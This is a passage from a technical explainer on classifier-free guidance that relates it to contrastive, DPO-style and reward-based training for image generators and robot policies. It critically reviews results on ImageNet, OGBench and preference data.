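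If this explanation is right, much of the calculation without the prompt duplicates the calculation with it. Zhou and colleagues reused part of the first calculation in the second, which cut the computation in the models' attention layers by about 25 per cent with little loss of quality. The idea of an implicit reward gives no reason to expect this saving. However, the repetition experiments always chose the most likely token. Random sampling would sometimes choose the edge of the bowl even without guidance, so the collapse into a single colour exaggerates the problem that guidance solves in ordinary use.

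Zhou and colleagues also argue that the repetition does not come from failed training. They analyse a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that learns from simplified images, each with a uniform background and a short block of texture. They prove that the trained network has a very low average loss, yet repeats the background for ever without guidance. With guidance at a suitable w, it reproduces every image exactly. The repetition occurs because texture occupies so little of each image, and measurements on ImageNet confirm that real photographs are also mostly smooth by area.

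But a model can have a low average loss and still make serious errors. In the simplified images, the prompt and the position determine exactly where the texture begins and what it looks like, so a perfect model would predict it with certainty and need no guidance. Suppose an image has 1,000 tokens, 7 of them texture, and a model predicts the background perfectly but gives each correct texture token a probability of only 1 in 1,000. Its average loss is only about 0.05 per token. The theorem therefore describes a model whose errors are concentrated in a small but important part of the image, and guidance works in this case by correcting them.

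## Guidance as the solution of contrastive and preference losses

If guidance corrects a trained network's errors, a better training loss might have prevented them and might have produced the guided scores directly. The objective claim is that guided scores or logits minimise a known training loss. The natural candidates are contrastive losses, which train a model on good and bad examples together. They need no human judges, because any labelled dataset supplies both kinds of example. For the label "malamute", a picture of a malamute is a good example, and a random picture is usually a bad one.

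### Preferring the right class

DPO can use such pairs directly. For each label c, class-contrastive DPO draws one image with that label and one from the whole collection, and treats the first as preferred. *MCLR* analyses this method and derives its optimum.

Take any two images x₁ and x₂. They form a pair with x₁ as the winner in proportion to p(x₁ | c)·p(x₂), and with x₂ as the winner in proportion to p(x₂ | c)·p(x₁). The share of these pairs that x₁ wins is therefore

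p(x₁ | c)·p(x₂) / [p(x₁ | c)·p(x₂) + p(x₂ | c)·p(x₁)] = σ( log [p(x₁ | c)/p(x₁)] − log [p(x₂ | c)/p(x₂)] )

DPO's loss is lowest when σ(r(x₁) − r(x₂)) equals this share for every pair, so the best reward is the log-likelihood ratio plus a constant. In ordinary DPO, the Bradley-Terry model is an assumption about how people choose. Here it holds exactly, with CFG's implicit reward as the reward. Since DPO writes its reward as β log(π/p_ref), the best model is

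π(x | c) ∝ p_ref(x | c) · [p(x | c)/p(x)]^(1/β)

If the reference model is the exact conditional model, this is the tilted distribution with w = 1/β. A model that fully minimised this loss would therefore satisfy the distribution claim, whereas guided diffusion generally does not.

The result depends on drawing the rejected image from the whole collection, including the right class. The algorithm printed in *MCLR* draws it only from other classes, which replaces p(x) in the formula with the distribution of everything except c. In the malamute and husky example, the malformed five-legged dog never occurs as a husky, so it would never be the rejected image. Its reward would then grow without limit, and the model would eventually generate nothing else. With the right class included, its reward stops at 0.69. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, excluding the right class matters little for most images,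 but it still removes the upper limit on the reward.

### Condition contrastive alignment

Chen, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Guidance-Free AR Visual Generation via Condition Contrastive Alignment*, reached the same optimum with a different loss. They wanted autoregressive image models to produce good pictures without guidance, which doubles the cost of sampling. Their method, condition contrastive alignment (CCA), trains a function r to tell correctly labelled images from mislabelled ones by minimising

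−E_correct[log σ(r)] − λ·E_mislabelled[log σ(−r)]

The mislabelled images come from shuffling the labels within a batch. With λ = 1, the loss for a given image x and label c is lowest when σ(r) equals the share of correctly labelled examples, p(x | c)/[p(x | c) + p(x)], so r equals the log-likelihood ratio log[p(x | c)/p(x)]. As in DPO, r is defined as β log(π/p_ref), where π is the model being fine-tuned and p_ref is a frozen copy of it from before fine-tuning.

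Because DPO compares two images with the same label, it leaves a free constant that can make the model's probabilities sum to 1. CCA scores each image separately, so it has no such constant. Normalisation instead depends on the weight λ, which lowers the optimal r by log λ. *MCLR* shows that CCA and class-contrastive DPO share an optimum only if λ has the value that makes the probabilities sum to 1.

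Chen and colleagues fine-tuned each model with this method for one pass through ImageNet, about 1 per cent of the original training. For LlamaGen-L, with 343 million parameters, the FID without guidance improved from 19.07 to 3.41 and the Inception score rose from 64.3 to 288.2. The 3-billion-parameter version improved from an FID of 9.38 to 2.69, while CFG reached 2.18. When they varied λ, FID and the Inception score traded off much as they do under CFG. They take this as experimental confirmation of the theoretical link between the two methods.

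Their settings make this confirmation doubtful. They fixed β at 0.02, which corresponds to w = 50, but compared CCA's pictures with guided ones made at w = 3. The correct λ cannot exceed the maximum of p(x | c)/p(x), which is roughly 1,000 on ImageNet, yet they set λ to 10,000 for the CCA pictures in that comparison. They also report that changing β had weaker and less predictable effects than changing λ, although the theory ties guidance strength to β. The fine-tuned models' quality therefore comes from partial training in a useful direction, and the formula for the optimum does not describe them.

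Chen and colleagues also assume that CFG itself samples the tilted distribution. This is false for autoregressive models as well as for diffusion, but for a different reason. The autoregressive sampler renormalises after every token, so it cannot account for later tokens. Suppose a picture consists of two tokens. The first determines whether the dog faces the camera, which has probability 0.5 both for malamutes and for the whole collection. From behind, all the dogs look alike. From the front, the second token adds a dark facial mask with probability 0.5 for malamutes and 0.25 overall. With w = 2, CFG does not change the probabilities for the first token, because the label does not affect them, so half the dogs face the camera. In the tilted distribution 69 per cent do, because only dogs facing the camera can show the mask and receive a high reward.

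### A disagreement about DPO

Chen and colleagues also tried DPO on class labels, but it worsened FID from 19.00 to 61.69 for LlamaGen-L and from 6.20 to 7.53 for VAR-d24, a model with a billion parameters. *MCLR* reports the opposite for VAR-d24, with class-contrastive DPO doing slightly better than CCA, and suggests that the earlier experiments did not implement DPO correctly.

Overtraining could explain the VAR result. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, DPO raised VAR-d24's Inception score from 154.3 to 232.6 but cut recall from 0.62 to 0.34, as very strong guidance tends to do. *MCLR* avoids this by evaluating the best checkpoint of each training run. But LlamaGen-L got worse on every measure, and the probability it gave to correctly labelled images fell throughout training. Chen and colleagues note that this is a familiar problem with DPO, which controls only the probability of preferred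 examples relative to rejected ones.

The choice of pairs could make the problem much worse. CCA's batches contain the same image with a right and a wrong label. If DPO compares these two, its loss depends only on r(x, c) − r(x, c′), where c′ is the wrong label. Lowering an image's reward by the same amount under all labels then leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss does not penalise the model for making real images less and less likely. Class-contrastive DPO avoids this by comparing two images with the same label. The CCA paper does not specify which kind of pair its DPO experiments used, so this is only a possible explanation.

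### A contrast that adds instead of multiplying

*MCLR* proposes maximum inter-class likelihood-ratio training to reduce the excess similarity between classes that Li and colleagues found in unguided images. The paper confirms the problem with a diffusion transformer, SiT-XL/2, on eight ImageNet classes, four easy to model and four hard. For each of the 28 pairs of classes, the FID between the two sets of generated images was lower than the FID between the two sets of real ones, with averages of 249.8 and 298.1. CFG with w = 1 raised the average for generated images to 310.5, slightly above the real value, and MCLR raised it to 287.7.

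MCLR trains the model q(x | c) to maximise

E_c[log q(x | c)] + w · { E_c[log q(x | c)] − E_all[log q(x | c)] }

where E_c averages over real images with label c, E_all averages over the whole collection, and w is the weight of the contrast. The first term is ordinary training, and the term in curly brackets raises the likelihood of the right class compared with everything else. Collecting terms turns the objective into Σ h(x)·log q(x | c), with

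h(x) = p(x | c) + w·[p(x | c) − p(x)]

If h is never negative, the best model is h itself, since h sums to 1. Where h is negative, the objective grows without limit as q(x | c) approaches zero. *MCLR* therefore imposes a small minimum probability. As that minimum shrinks to zero, the optimum becomes the positive part of h, rescaled to sum to 1.

The next table compares this additive optimum with the tilted distribution for the three pictures in the malamute example. The figures are percentages.

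| | Ordinary dog | Blue-eyed dog | Five-legged dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malamute model | 90.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Tilted, w = 0.5 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| Additive, w = 0.5 | 97.5 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Tilted, w = 4 | 85.3 | under 0.1 | 14.6 |
| Additive, w = 4 | 96.2 | 0.0 | 3.8 |

The additive optimum removes ambiguous pictures sooner than the tilted distribution does, and it gives much less weight to the drawing error. The five-legged dog's share never exceeds 6.25 per cent, however large w becomes, while in the tilted distribution it approaches 100 per cent. *MCLR* notes more generally that the ratio p(x | c)/p(x) can become extreme for outputs that are rare in the whole collection.

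The contrast multiplies the probability of an output by 1 + w − w/R before rescaling, where R is the ratio p(x | c)/p(x). No single reward gives this multiplier at every w, so the additive optimum is not a tilt by CFG's implicit reward. But the multiplier increases with R, so the average log-likelihood ratio goes up. MCLR's optimum therefore satisfies the improvement claim for CFG's reward but not the distribution claim.

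When the starting point is an imperfect model, p_ref replaces the first p(x | c) in h. Suppose that 20 per cent of the malamute model's pictures come from the whole collection. Then p_ref is 0.8·p(x | malamute) + 0.2·p(x), and a contrast with w = 0.2 restores the true distribution exactly. In a simulation with four clusters of points, where this leakage was 75 per cent, MCLR came closest to the true distribution at w = 0.75, and overly strong settings of both MCLR and CFG distorted the clusters. These examples apply the error-correction account of guidance to one specific kind of error, and *MCLR* acknowledges that the errors of real models are probably more complex.

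### Guidance that adapts to the image

For a diffusion model, MCLR replaces the likelihoods with denoising errors. When the network receives the label c, the loss is lower if the error is low on images of class c and high on images of other classes.

To find the best score s at a noisy image xₜ, we need to know what the network is trying to predict. Its target is a known vector that points from the noisy image towards the clean one. Many clean images could lie behind xₜ. The average of their targets is s(xₜ | c) if they all belong to class c, and s(xₜ) if they come from the whole collection. The expected squared error is the squared distance from s to this average, plus the spread of the targets, which the network cannot change. At xₜ the loss is therefore proportional to

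(1 + w)·‖s − s(xₜ | c)‖² − (w/R)·‖s − s(xₜ)‖²

apart from terms that do not involve s. Here R is p(xₜ | c)/p(xₜ), and the factor 1/R appears because xₜ is 1/R times as common in the whole collection as in class c. Setting the derivative to zero gives

s = s(xₜ | c) + α·[s(xₜ | c) − s(xₜ)], with α = w/[(1 + w)·R − w]

This has the form of CFG, except that the guidance strength α varies with the noisy image and is lower when the image already fits the label. With w = 1, α is 0.33 for an image that is twice as likely under the label as in general (R = 2), 1 for an image that is equally likely either way (R = 1) and 5 for an image that is only 0.6 times as likely under the label (R = 0.6).

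The formula fails when R is 0.5 or less, because the negative term of the loss is then at least as strong as the positive term, and lengthening the score in the right direction keeps lowering the loss. *MCLR* therefore limits the length of the score and proves that at such points the best score has the maximum length and points in the direction in which (1 + w)·p(xₜ | c) − w·p(xₜ) rises fastest.

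### The loss that the guided score minimises

Ordinary CFG uses the same strength for every image. To obtain it, Theorem 3 in *MCLR* multiplies each squared error on images from the whole collection by R. This cancels the factor 1/R, and the loss at xₜ becomes

(1 + w)·‖s − s(xₜ | c)‖² − w·‖s − s(xₜ)‖²

When we multiply out the squares, ‖s‖² appears 1 + w times with a plus sign and w times with a minus sign, so one copy remains. Completing the square gives

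‖s − { s(xₜ | c) + w·[s(xₜ | c) − s(xₜ)] }‖² + constant

The expression in curly brackets is the guided score, and it is the loss's only minimum for every noisy image, noise level and positive w. For example, suppose an image has one pixel, the conditional score is −1, the unconditional score is −0.5 and w = 2. The loss is then 3(s + 1)² − 2(s + 0.5)² = (s + 2)² − 1.5, which is lowest at s = −2. The CFG formula gives the same value, −1 + 2·(−1 + 0.5) = −2.

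R is large for a noisy picture that could easily pass for class c. The weighted loss therefore concentrates on pictures of other classes that the model might confuse with c, and gives little weight to those that are obviously different. *MCLR* compares this to hard-negative mining, a standard technique of training on the most confusing wrong examples. On this basis, the paper describes CFG as contrastive alignment during sampling.

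### What the theorem establishes

The theorem is correct, so the objective claim is literally true. But we learn less about guidance from it than the description suggests, mainly because the match comes from the weights. By Bayes' rule, R equals p(c | xₜ)/p(c), so training with this loss would first require an accurate classifier for noisy images, or the two densities that the model is supposed to learn.

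Other weights lead to other kinds of guidance. If we multiply the errors by g·R instead of R, the minimiser is a guided score with strength

wg/(1 + w − wg)

We can obtain any non-negative guidance strength by choosing g separately for each image and noise level. For instance, setting g = 1 at middle noise levels and g = 0 elsewhere gives guidance in a limited interval. Every such schedule minimises a contrastive loss of this type, so the theorem is no reason to prefer CFG's constant strength.

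The difficulty is clearest in the completed square, where the weighted loss is, apart from a constant, the squared distance to the guided score. The guided score minimises this loss trivially, since any function minimises the squared distance to itself. The theorem still has content because a program could estimate the loss from labelled images and R without computing a guided score.

*MCLR* extends the result to any two distributions. If the good examples come from a strong model and the bad ones from a weak model, the minimiser is the autoguidance score. The paper correctly presents this as a common framework for many guidance methods. But the framework also covers the models that Karras and colleagues damaged in different ways, for which guidance failed at every strength. Those guided scores also exactly minimise their contrastive loss, so the theorem cannot explain why guidance improves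 images.

The theorem also applies to scores, not to the images a sampler produces from them. In the earlier Gaussian example, the deterministic and stochastic samplers produced different distributions from the same guided scores, and the theorem is compatible with both. The original likelihood objective doesn't determine which distribution to expect either, because, as *MCLR* notes, replacing likelihoods with denoising errors changes the objective.

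### The same scores without a contrast

A loss with no bad examples at all can have the same minimiser. In *Visual Generation Without Guidance*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) propose guidance-free training, which starts from the CFG formula and solves it for the conditional score:

s(xₜ | c) = [1/(1 + w)]·(guided score) + [w/(1 + w)]·s(xₜ)

A network can learn the left side of the equation, the conditional score, through ordinary training on correctly labelled images. Guidance-free training therefore mixes a new network's output with the unconditional prediction, in the proportions on the right side, and trains the mixture with the usual squared error. The loss is lowest when the mixture equals the conditional score, which happens only when the new network outputs the guided score.

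This supports the objective claim better than the weighted loss does, because the program needs only labelled images and an unconditional model, which the same network can supply. It also undermines the contrastive reading of CFG. If losses with and without bad examples both lead to the guided score, the fact that it minimises a contrastive loss does not make guidance contrastive.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned DiT-XL, a diffusion transformer, for 2 per cent of its original training and obtained an FID of 1.99 without guidance, against 2.11 with CFG. Sampling then takes half as much compute, but each training step takes 19 per cent longer. The network receives the guidance strength as an extra input, so users can still adjust it after training, whereas CCA and MCLR each produce a model with a fixed balance between fidelity and variety.

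Chen and colleagues describe their target as the tilted distribution, but their theorem concerns only the guided score, and sampling with that score does not generally produce the tilted distribution. The difference is easiest to see in autoregressive models, where they apply the same method to logits. In the two-token picture example, a perfectly trained guidance-free model would make 50 per cent of the dogs face the camera, as CFG does, while a model at the optimum of class-contrastive DPO would make 69 per cent of them do so.

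### Contrastive flow matching

A contrastive loss can push classes apart without resembling CFG. Flow matching is closely related to diffusion training. Its network predicts a velocity, which is the direction and speed at which a noisy image should move to become a clean one. A simple formula converts velocities into scores. *Contrastive Flow Matching* (2025) adds a term, with a weight of 0.05, that pushes the predicted velocity away from the correct velocity for another training example. In a small demonstration with two classes of points on a plane, ordinary training produced overlapping paths and left some points between the classes, while the contrastive version kept the classes apart.

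*MCLR* derives the optimum of this kind of loss. In terms of velocities, it is

(1 + w)·v(xₜ | c) − w·v̄ₜ

where v(xₜ | c) is the ordinary conditional velocity and v̄ₜ is the average velocity over all training examples at that noise level. CFG would instead subtract w·v(xₜ), the unconditional velocity for the particular noisy image. Contrastive flow matching subtracts the same vector from every image because it picks the other example without regard to xₜ. Its correction can therefore remain large for an image whose class is already obvious, where CFG's may be small.

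*MCLR* reports that, under matched settings, contrastive flow matching improved a model only briefly before the results deteriorated, while MCLR brought larger and longer-lasting gains. However, the test put contrastive flow matching at a disadvantage. Even with the largest share of ordinary training tested, the contrastive term had at least three times the relative weight used in *Contrastive Flow Matching*. Without ordinary training, the squared terms in the contrastive flow matching loss cancel and the loss has no minimum, so deterioration was to be expected.

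### Results on ImageNet

*MCLR* compares the methods on three diffusion models (EDM2-S, EDM2-L and SiT-XL/2) and one autoregressive model (VAR-d24). The table gives the FD-DINOv2 distance between generated and real images, where lower is better, with recall in brackets.

| | EDM2-S | EDM2-L | SiT-XL/2 | VAR-d24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 95.20 (0.614) | 67.70 (0.610) | 184.36 (0.683) | 182.12 (0.623) |
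| CFG | 43.75 (0.565) | 39.86 (0.512) | 50.23 (0.506) | 45.08 (0.542) |
| MCLR | 52.69 (0.505) | 42.50 (0.492) | 45.96 (0.488) | 44.31 (0.404) |
| Class-contrastive DPO | 60.98 (0.536) | 51.92 (0.544) | 47.20 (0.451) | 46.63 (0.433) |
| CCA | 62.36 (0.557) | 51.45 (0.574) | 60.20 (0.551) | 46.82 (0.448) |

All three training methods achieve most of CFG's improvement with half the sampling compute. MCLR has the lowest distance of the three on every model, and a lower distance than CFG on SiT-XL/2 and VAR-d24. But its recall is lower than CFG's on all four models, so its images cover less of the variety in the real ones.

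The paper applied CFG at all noise levels, although it works better when limited to the middle ones, so in this respect the comparison favours the training methods. *MCLR* prefers FD-DINOv2 to FID for the EDM2 models because, with both CFG and MCLR, FID often failed to improve or got worse even when the images looked clearly better.

These results do not test Theorem 3, since the researchers trained without the weights that make the guided score optimal. For the main results they also left out the ordinary denoising term, which is equivalent to making w infinite. The best guidance strength then becomes α = 1/(R − 1), and the loss has no minimum at any noisy image for which R is 1 or less, so training has to stop early. On SiT-XL/2, performance peaked within 1,000 steps and could then decline. Adding the denoising term with a weight of 1 or 5 moved the peak past 2,000 and 19,000 steps respectively.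 The reported scores come from the best checkpoint, so they describe a model that has moved in the direction the loss favours without minimising it.

Class-contrastive DPO and CCA should lead to the same distribution when λ is right, but on SiT-XL/2, DPO reached a distance of 47.20 and CCA only 60.20. This gap shows how far training can be from its theoretical optimum. For diffusion models, both methods also replace likelihoods with denoising errors, which weakens the theoretical equivalence.

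Direct discriminative optimisation, tested in the same experiments, uses CCA's loss but contrasts real images with generated ones instead of one class with another. It reduced the distance from 95.20 to 72.97 on EDM2-S and from 67.70 to 49.47 on EDM2-L, where the result was lower than with CCA or class-contrastive DPO. It also raised recall, from 0.614 to 0.642 on EDM2-S and from 0.610 to 0.652 on EDM2-L, whereas CFG and all three class-based methods lowered it. A contrast that targets the model's own errors can therefore improve images considerably without making them less varied and more typical of their class.

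## Guidance towards a known reward

When the condition is a class label, we have to infer guidance's implicit reward from the models' likelihoods. Some researchers avoid this by choosing a reward first and training the model on a "good" label computed from it. They can then measure whether guidance raises the reward. The clearest examples come from robotics, where the generative model produces actions instead of pictures.

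### Labelling actions as good or bad

A policy is a model that gives a probability to each action a in each situation, or state, s. In offline reinforcement learning, developers start from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour, often mediocre, and want a policy that does better. They judge an action by its advantage A(s, a), the change in expected total reward if the agent takes action a once in state s and then behaves as in the recordings, compared with behaving that way throughout. The advantage is zero in every state when averaged over the recorded behaviour's own actions.

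Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, apply CFG to this problem. In the simplest version of their method, CFGRL, a separate value network estimates the advantage of each recorded action. The action is labelled "good" if its advantage is zero or more and "bad" otherwise. One flow-matching network then learns to imitate the recorded actions, seeing the label in 90 per cent of training examples and no label in the rest. At each sampling step, CFGRL combines the network's predictions with the label "good" and with no label, just as CFG does for images. With the unlabelled policy p(a | s) as the reference model, the target is

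q(a | s) ∝ p(a | s) · p(good | s, a)¹⁺ʷ

Users can change w after training. Earlier methods for turning a value network into a policy fix the balance between reward and closeness to the data during training, so each new setting requires retraining.

### Why reweighting cannot make a policy worse

The guarantee behind CFGRL holds for any policy of the form q(a | s) = p(a | s)·f(A)/Z, where f is bounded, never negative and never decreases as the advantage rises. Draw two actions independently from p, and call their advantages A and A′. Whichever action has the higher advantage has at least as large a weight, so

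[f(A) − f(A′)] · [A − A′] ≥ 0

Multiplying out and averaging over both draws gives

2·E_p[f(A)·A] − 2·E_p[f(A)]·E_p[A] ≥ 0

Since Z = E_p[f(A)], dividing this by 2Z gives E_q[A] ≥ E_p[A] = 0, so the new policy's expected advantage is nonnegative in every state.

A standard argument extends this from one action to a whole task. If the agent uses the new policy for its first action and the old one afterwards, its expected total reward cannot fall, because the expected advantage of the first action is at least zero. The same reasoning applies to each later action in turn, so using the new policy throughout cannot lower the expected total either.

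This improvement claim concerns a reward chosen beforehand and covers every w ≥ −1. Frans and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes exact advantages and exact sampling from q. Value networks make errors, and guided diffusion does not generally sample from its target distribution. The proof also compares q only with the unlabelled policy, so it does not guarantee that strong guidance beats weak guidance.

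### A strength setting that should do nothing

Suppose a robot can reverse, wait or advance, with advantages A of −2, 0 and 1. The next table compares the yes/no label with a graded label, where the probability of "good" is proportional to exp(A).

| | Reverse | Wait | Advance | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded behaviour | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Yes/no label, w = 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
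| Yes/no label, w = 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Graded label, w = 0 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Graded label, w = 1 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

With the yes/no label, p(good | s, a) is always 0 or 1, so raising it to a power changes nothing. Guidance should therefore add no improvement beyond what comes from conditioning on "good". Frans and colleagues point this out, but report that varying w still improved performance in practice and do not explain why.

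The most likely explanation is that the sampler does not sample from its target distribution. As in Chidambaram and colleagues' example of two separate intervals, guidance may push actions away from the bad ones even though all the good ones have the same log-likelihood ratio. This helps if the advantage keeps rising in that direction, and hurts if the best action is close to the bad ones. Network errors could also contribute, since an imperfect network will sometimes produce bad actions even when the label is "good", and guidance could make those actions less frequent. Neither mechanism is part of the proof.

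The yes/no version was still competitive. Frans and colleagues tested it on 17 simulated tasks against up to four other ways of extracting a policy from the same value network, and chose the best of five guidance strengths for each task. CFGRL came first or tied for first on 13 tasks. On one version of a task that involves fitting a square nut onto a peg, it succeeded 50 per cent of the time, against 16 per cent for the best alternative. But it lost by 19 per cent to 38 on a maze with teleporters. On another maze it averaged 75 per cent, with a standard deviation of 43 points over four training runs. These comparisons test the whole method, and w = 0 was one of the five strengths, so they do not show how much guidance itself contributed.

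### Reaching a goal

The second version of CFGRL needs no value network. The label is now a goal g, such as a place in a maze, and the network learns which actions in the recordings came before reaching it. Bayes' rule gives

log p(a | s, g) − log p(a | s) = log p(g | s, a) − log p(g | s)

Here p(g | s, a) is the probability of finding the agent at the goal at a random later time, with earlier times more likely to be drawn. Apart from a constant factor, this is the expected reward for an agent whose only reward comes from being at g. CFG's implicit reward is therefore the logarithm of the action's true value, plus a term that is the same for every action. This reward is also graded, so the strength of guidance should matter.

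Frans and colleagues compared the same kind of policy with and without guidance on 24 tasks from OGBench, a collection of simulated robot problems, and fixed w at 2 throughout. On 17 of the tasks, they also tested hierarchical policies, in which one network picks intermediate goals and another picks actions to reach them, and applied guidance to both networks. The table gives success rates in per cent, with averages calculated from the published results.

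| Task | Type of policy | No guidance | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a cube, from camera images | Single | 13 | 37 |
| Giant maze, point robot | Single | 4 | 30 |
| Medium maze, humanoid robot | Hierarchical | 23 | 64 |
| Moving two cubes, from camera images | Single | 10 | 7 |
| Large maze, point robot | Hierarchical | 75 | 57 |
| Average of 24 tasks | Single | 16.6 | 22.2 |
| Average of 17 tasks | Hierarchical | 27.9 | 40.6 |

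Guidance raised the success rate of single policies on 17 tasks, lowered it on three and left it unchanged on four. Of the hierarchical policies, only the one for the large maze got worse. This is good evidence that guidance can raise a known reward, but part of the gain might come from making actions less random, and none of the baselines tests for that.

The fall from 75 to 57 per cent doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that a guided policy does at least as well as one that ignores the goal. A policy that ignores the goal almost never succeeds in these mazes. The theorem doesn't guarantee how two positive strengths will compare, because p(g | s, a) assumes that the agent will go back to the recorded behaviour after its next action. The best action for an agent that will soon wander aimlessly may not be the best for one that will keep heading for the goal. Frans and colleagues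 also found that performance sometimes declined at high strengths, and think this was probably because the policy had moved too far from the data.

### Asking for a high score

A yes/no label treats a barely adequate action and an excellent one alike. The obvious remedy is to train on the advantage itself and then request a high value. Zhou and Levine (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*, show that CFG then follows the wrong reward. Suppose that the label y equals the advantage plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². The log-likelihood ratio becomes

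log p(a | s, y) − log p(a | s) = −(y − A)²/(2σ²) + constant

An action scores highest when its advantage equals the requested value. If the user asks for an advantage of 1, an action with an advantage of 3 scores no better than one with −1. Stronger guidance keeps the policy closer to the requested value. Asking for an enormous value does not solve the problem either, because the training data contains no such examples and the network may produce bad actions.

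The solution is to compare two requests, a high one y₊ and a low one y₋. The squared terms in A cancel, which leaves

log p(a | s, y₊) − log p(a | s, y₋) = (y₊ − y₋)·A/σ² + constant

Zhou and Levine multiply the corresponding difference in scores by a strength k and add it to the score of the unlabelled policy. The target is then exactly the tilted distribution for the advantage, p(a | s)·exp(A/β), with 1/β = k(y₊ − y₋)/σ². This result requires noise in the label. If each label were the exact advantage, no action could have both labels, and the ratio between the two policies would be zero or infinite wherever it was defined.

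Guidance also requires a network that responds to the label, because amplifying the difference between two labels achieves little if the network responds almost identically to both. Zhou and Levine found on 20 OGBench tasks that policies trained in the usual way largely ignored the label. Replacing the true advantages with random ones hardly changed the direction of the training updates. Moving the requested advantage from the 10th to the 90th percentile had less than half as much effect on the action as changing the random starting noise.

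Their method therefore trains the labelled policy as a correction to the unlabelled one, so that it cannot reduce its loss only by relearning ordinary imitation. The method also creates extra training examples by sampling actions from the unlabelled policy and estimating their advantages. Zhou and Levine report that the full method outperformed earlier ones on 26 simulated tasks. CFGRL usually did worse, which they attribute to the information its yes/no label discards.

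### Physical robots

The yes/no label has nevertheless been used on real robots. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the company Physical Intelligence that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. A value network learns to predict how many steps remain before the robot completes its task, and developers use it to label each recorded action as an improvement or not. The policy trains on all the data, including failures, with this label as an extra input. Amin and colleagues describe the formula as most closely related to CFGRL, and note that an exponent of 1 (w = 0 in the notation used here) gives the labelled policy without guidance.

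On some of the hardest tasks, the full training recipe more than doubled the number of tasks the robot finished in a given time and roughly halved its failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. The recipe also includes practice on the robot and corrections by human operators, so these gains can't be attributed to guidance alone. Still, they show that a label computed from a reward can be useful outside simulations. Frans and colleagues had tested CFGRL only in simulations.

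The same formula can also make a policy pursue reward less strongly. *CFG-Policy* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines a frozen policy that explores with a second policy that learns from rewards. It uses a w between −1 and 0, which places the mixture between the two policies instead of beyond the second. The mixture collects experience during training, but the reward-trained policy is evaluated alone. On a simulated four-legged robot task, this raised one learning algorithm's final score from −24 to 1,425. CFG's formula improved the reward indirectly here, by making the training data more varied.

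### Human preferences as the condition

For images, people's choices can take the place of the advantage. Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, begin with a model trained by DPO and treat it as the conditional model, with the original model as the unconditional one. Guidance multiplies the difference between their scores by k = 1 + w. If p_ref is the original model and r is DPO's implicit reward, the target is

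p_ref(x | c) · [π_DPO(x | c)/p_ref(x | c)]ᵏ ∝ p_ref(x | c) · exp(k·r/β)

Guidance is therefore meant to approximate the model that DPO would have reached with a KL penalty k times smaller. Jiang and colleagues use this to train the model only lightly, which gives it less opportunity to overfit the preference data, and then amplify the small change it has learned with guidance.

Instead of using DPO, a second version of the method trains one copy of the original model only on the images people preferred and another only on those they rejected, both with the ordinary diffusion loss. The sampler then adds k times the difference between the two copies' scores to the original model's score.

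We can work out which reward this difference represents. Suppose that both images in each pair come from the same distribution for a given prompt, and that an image x beats a random rival with probability P(x). The density of x among the winners is then proportional to P(x), and among the losers to 1 − P(x), so

log p_winners(x) − log p_losers(x) = log [P(x)/(1 − P(x))]

An image that wins half of its comparisons gets a reward of 0, and one that wins 80 per cent gets log 4 = 1.39. Under the Bradley-Terry model, P(x) rises with the true reward, so the argument about reweighted policies applies here too. With exact scores and exact sampling, guidance by winners and losers cannot lower the average true reward. However, it generally samples from a distribution tilted by the log-odds of winning rather than by the true reward.

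Jiang and colleagues trained on about 900,000 pairs from the Pick-a-Pic collection. They compared each method's images with those of the unmodified base model, using six automatic scoring models on two sets of prompts. The table gives the average percentage of comparisons each method won.

| | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.8 | 65.2 |
| Guidance with a DPO-trained model | 63.7 | 70.3 |
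| Guidance with winner and loser models | 68.8 | 70.8 |
| SPO | 61.0 | 76.9 |
| SPO with winner and loser guidance | 71.7 | 82.2 |

SPO is a hybrid method that trains auxiliary reward models during DPO training. Jiang and colleagues trained their winner and loser models from the base model and then used them to guide SPO without retraining. The guidance still helped, which suggests that the difference between the two models captures something about preferences in general. The gains over DPO are less consistent, since guidance with a DPO-trained model was no better than DPO itself on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Diffusion-KTO, another training method, had a win rate of 69.9 per cent on that model without this guidance.

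Only models scored these images, and one of them, PickScore, comes from the same project as the training data. Scores generally rose until k reached about 6 and then fell. The researchers also observed that the images became less natural as guidance increased, and eventually chaotic. Even a reward derived from human choices can therefore be over-optimised.

Training can also use the contrast between winners and losers. In *DiffusionNFT* (2025), a reinforcement learning method, a diffusion model generates images, a reward separates them into positive and negative examples, and the model learns from the contrast using a form of its ordinary loss. The paper reports that the method is up to 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO, an earlier reinforcement learning method, and that it produces a single model that outperforms baselines that use CFG.

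### Several rewards at once

Dufour, Degeorge and colleagues (2026), in *MIRO*, put the rewards into the original training. Seven automatic models score each of 16 million training images for qualities such as beauty, agreement with the caption and scientific correctness. The generator receives these scores, sorted into bins, along with the caption. When generating, it makes one prediction for the highest scores and another for the lowest, and guidance exaggerates the difference:

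guided prediction = v(xₜ | c, high) + w · [v(xₜ | c, high) − v(xₜ | c, low)]

The baseline is the same 360-million-parameter network trained without scores. GenEval tests whether an image contains the right objects in the right colours, numbers and positions. It is not one of the seven rewards. In the last three rows, half of the training captions came from another AI model.

| | GenEval | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
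|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 52 | 5.18 | 0.52 |
| Aesthetic score only | 33 | 6.65 | 0.00 |
| All seven rewards | 57 | 6.28 | 1.06 |
| Baseline, synthetic captions | 57 | 4.96 | 0.52 |
| All seven, synthetic captions | 68 | 6.28 | 1.11 |
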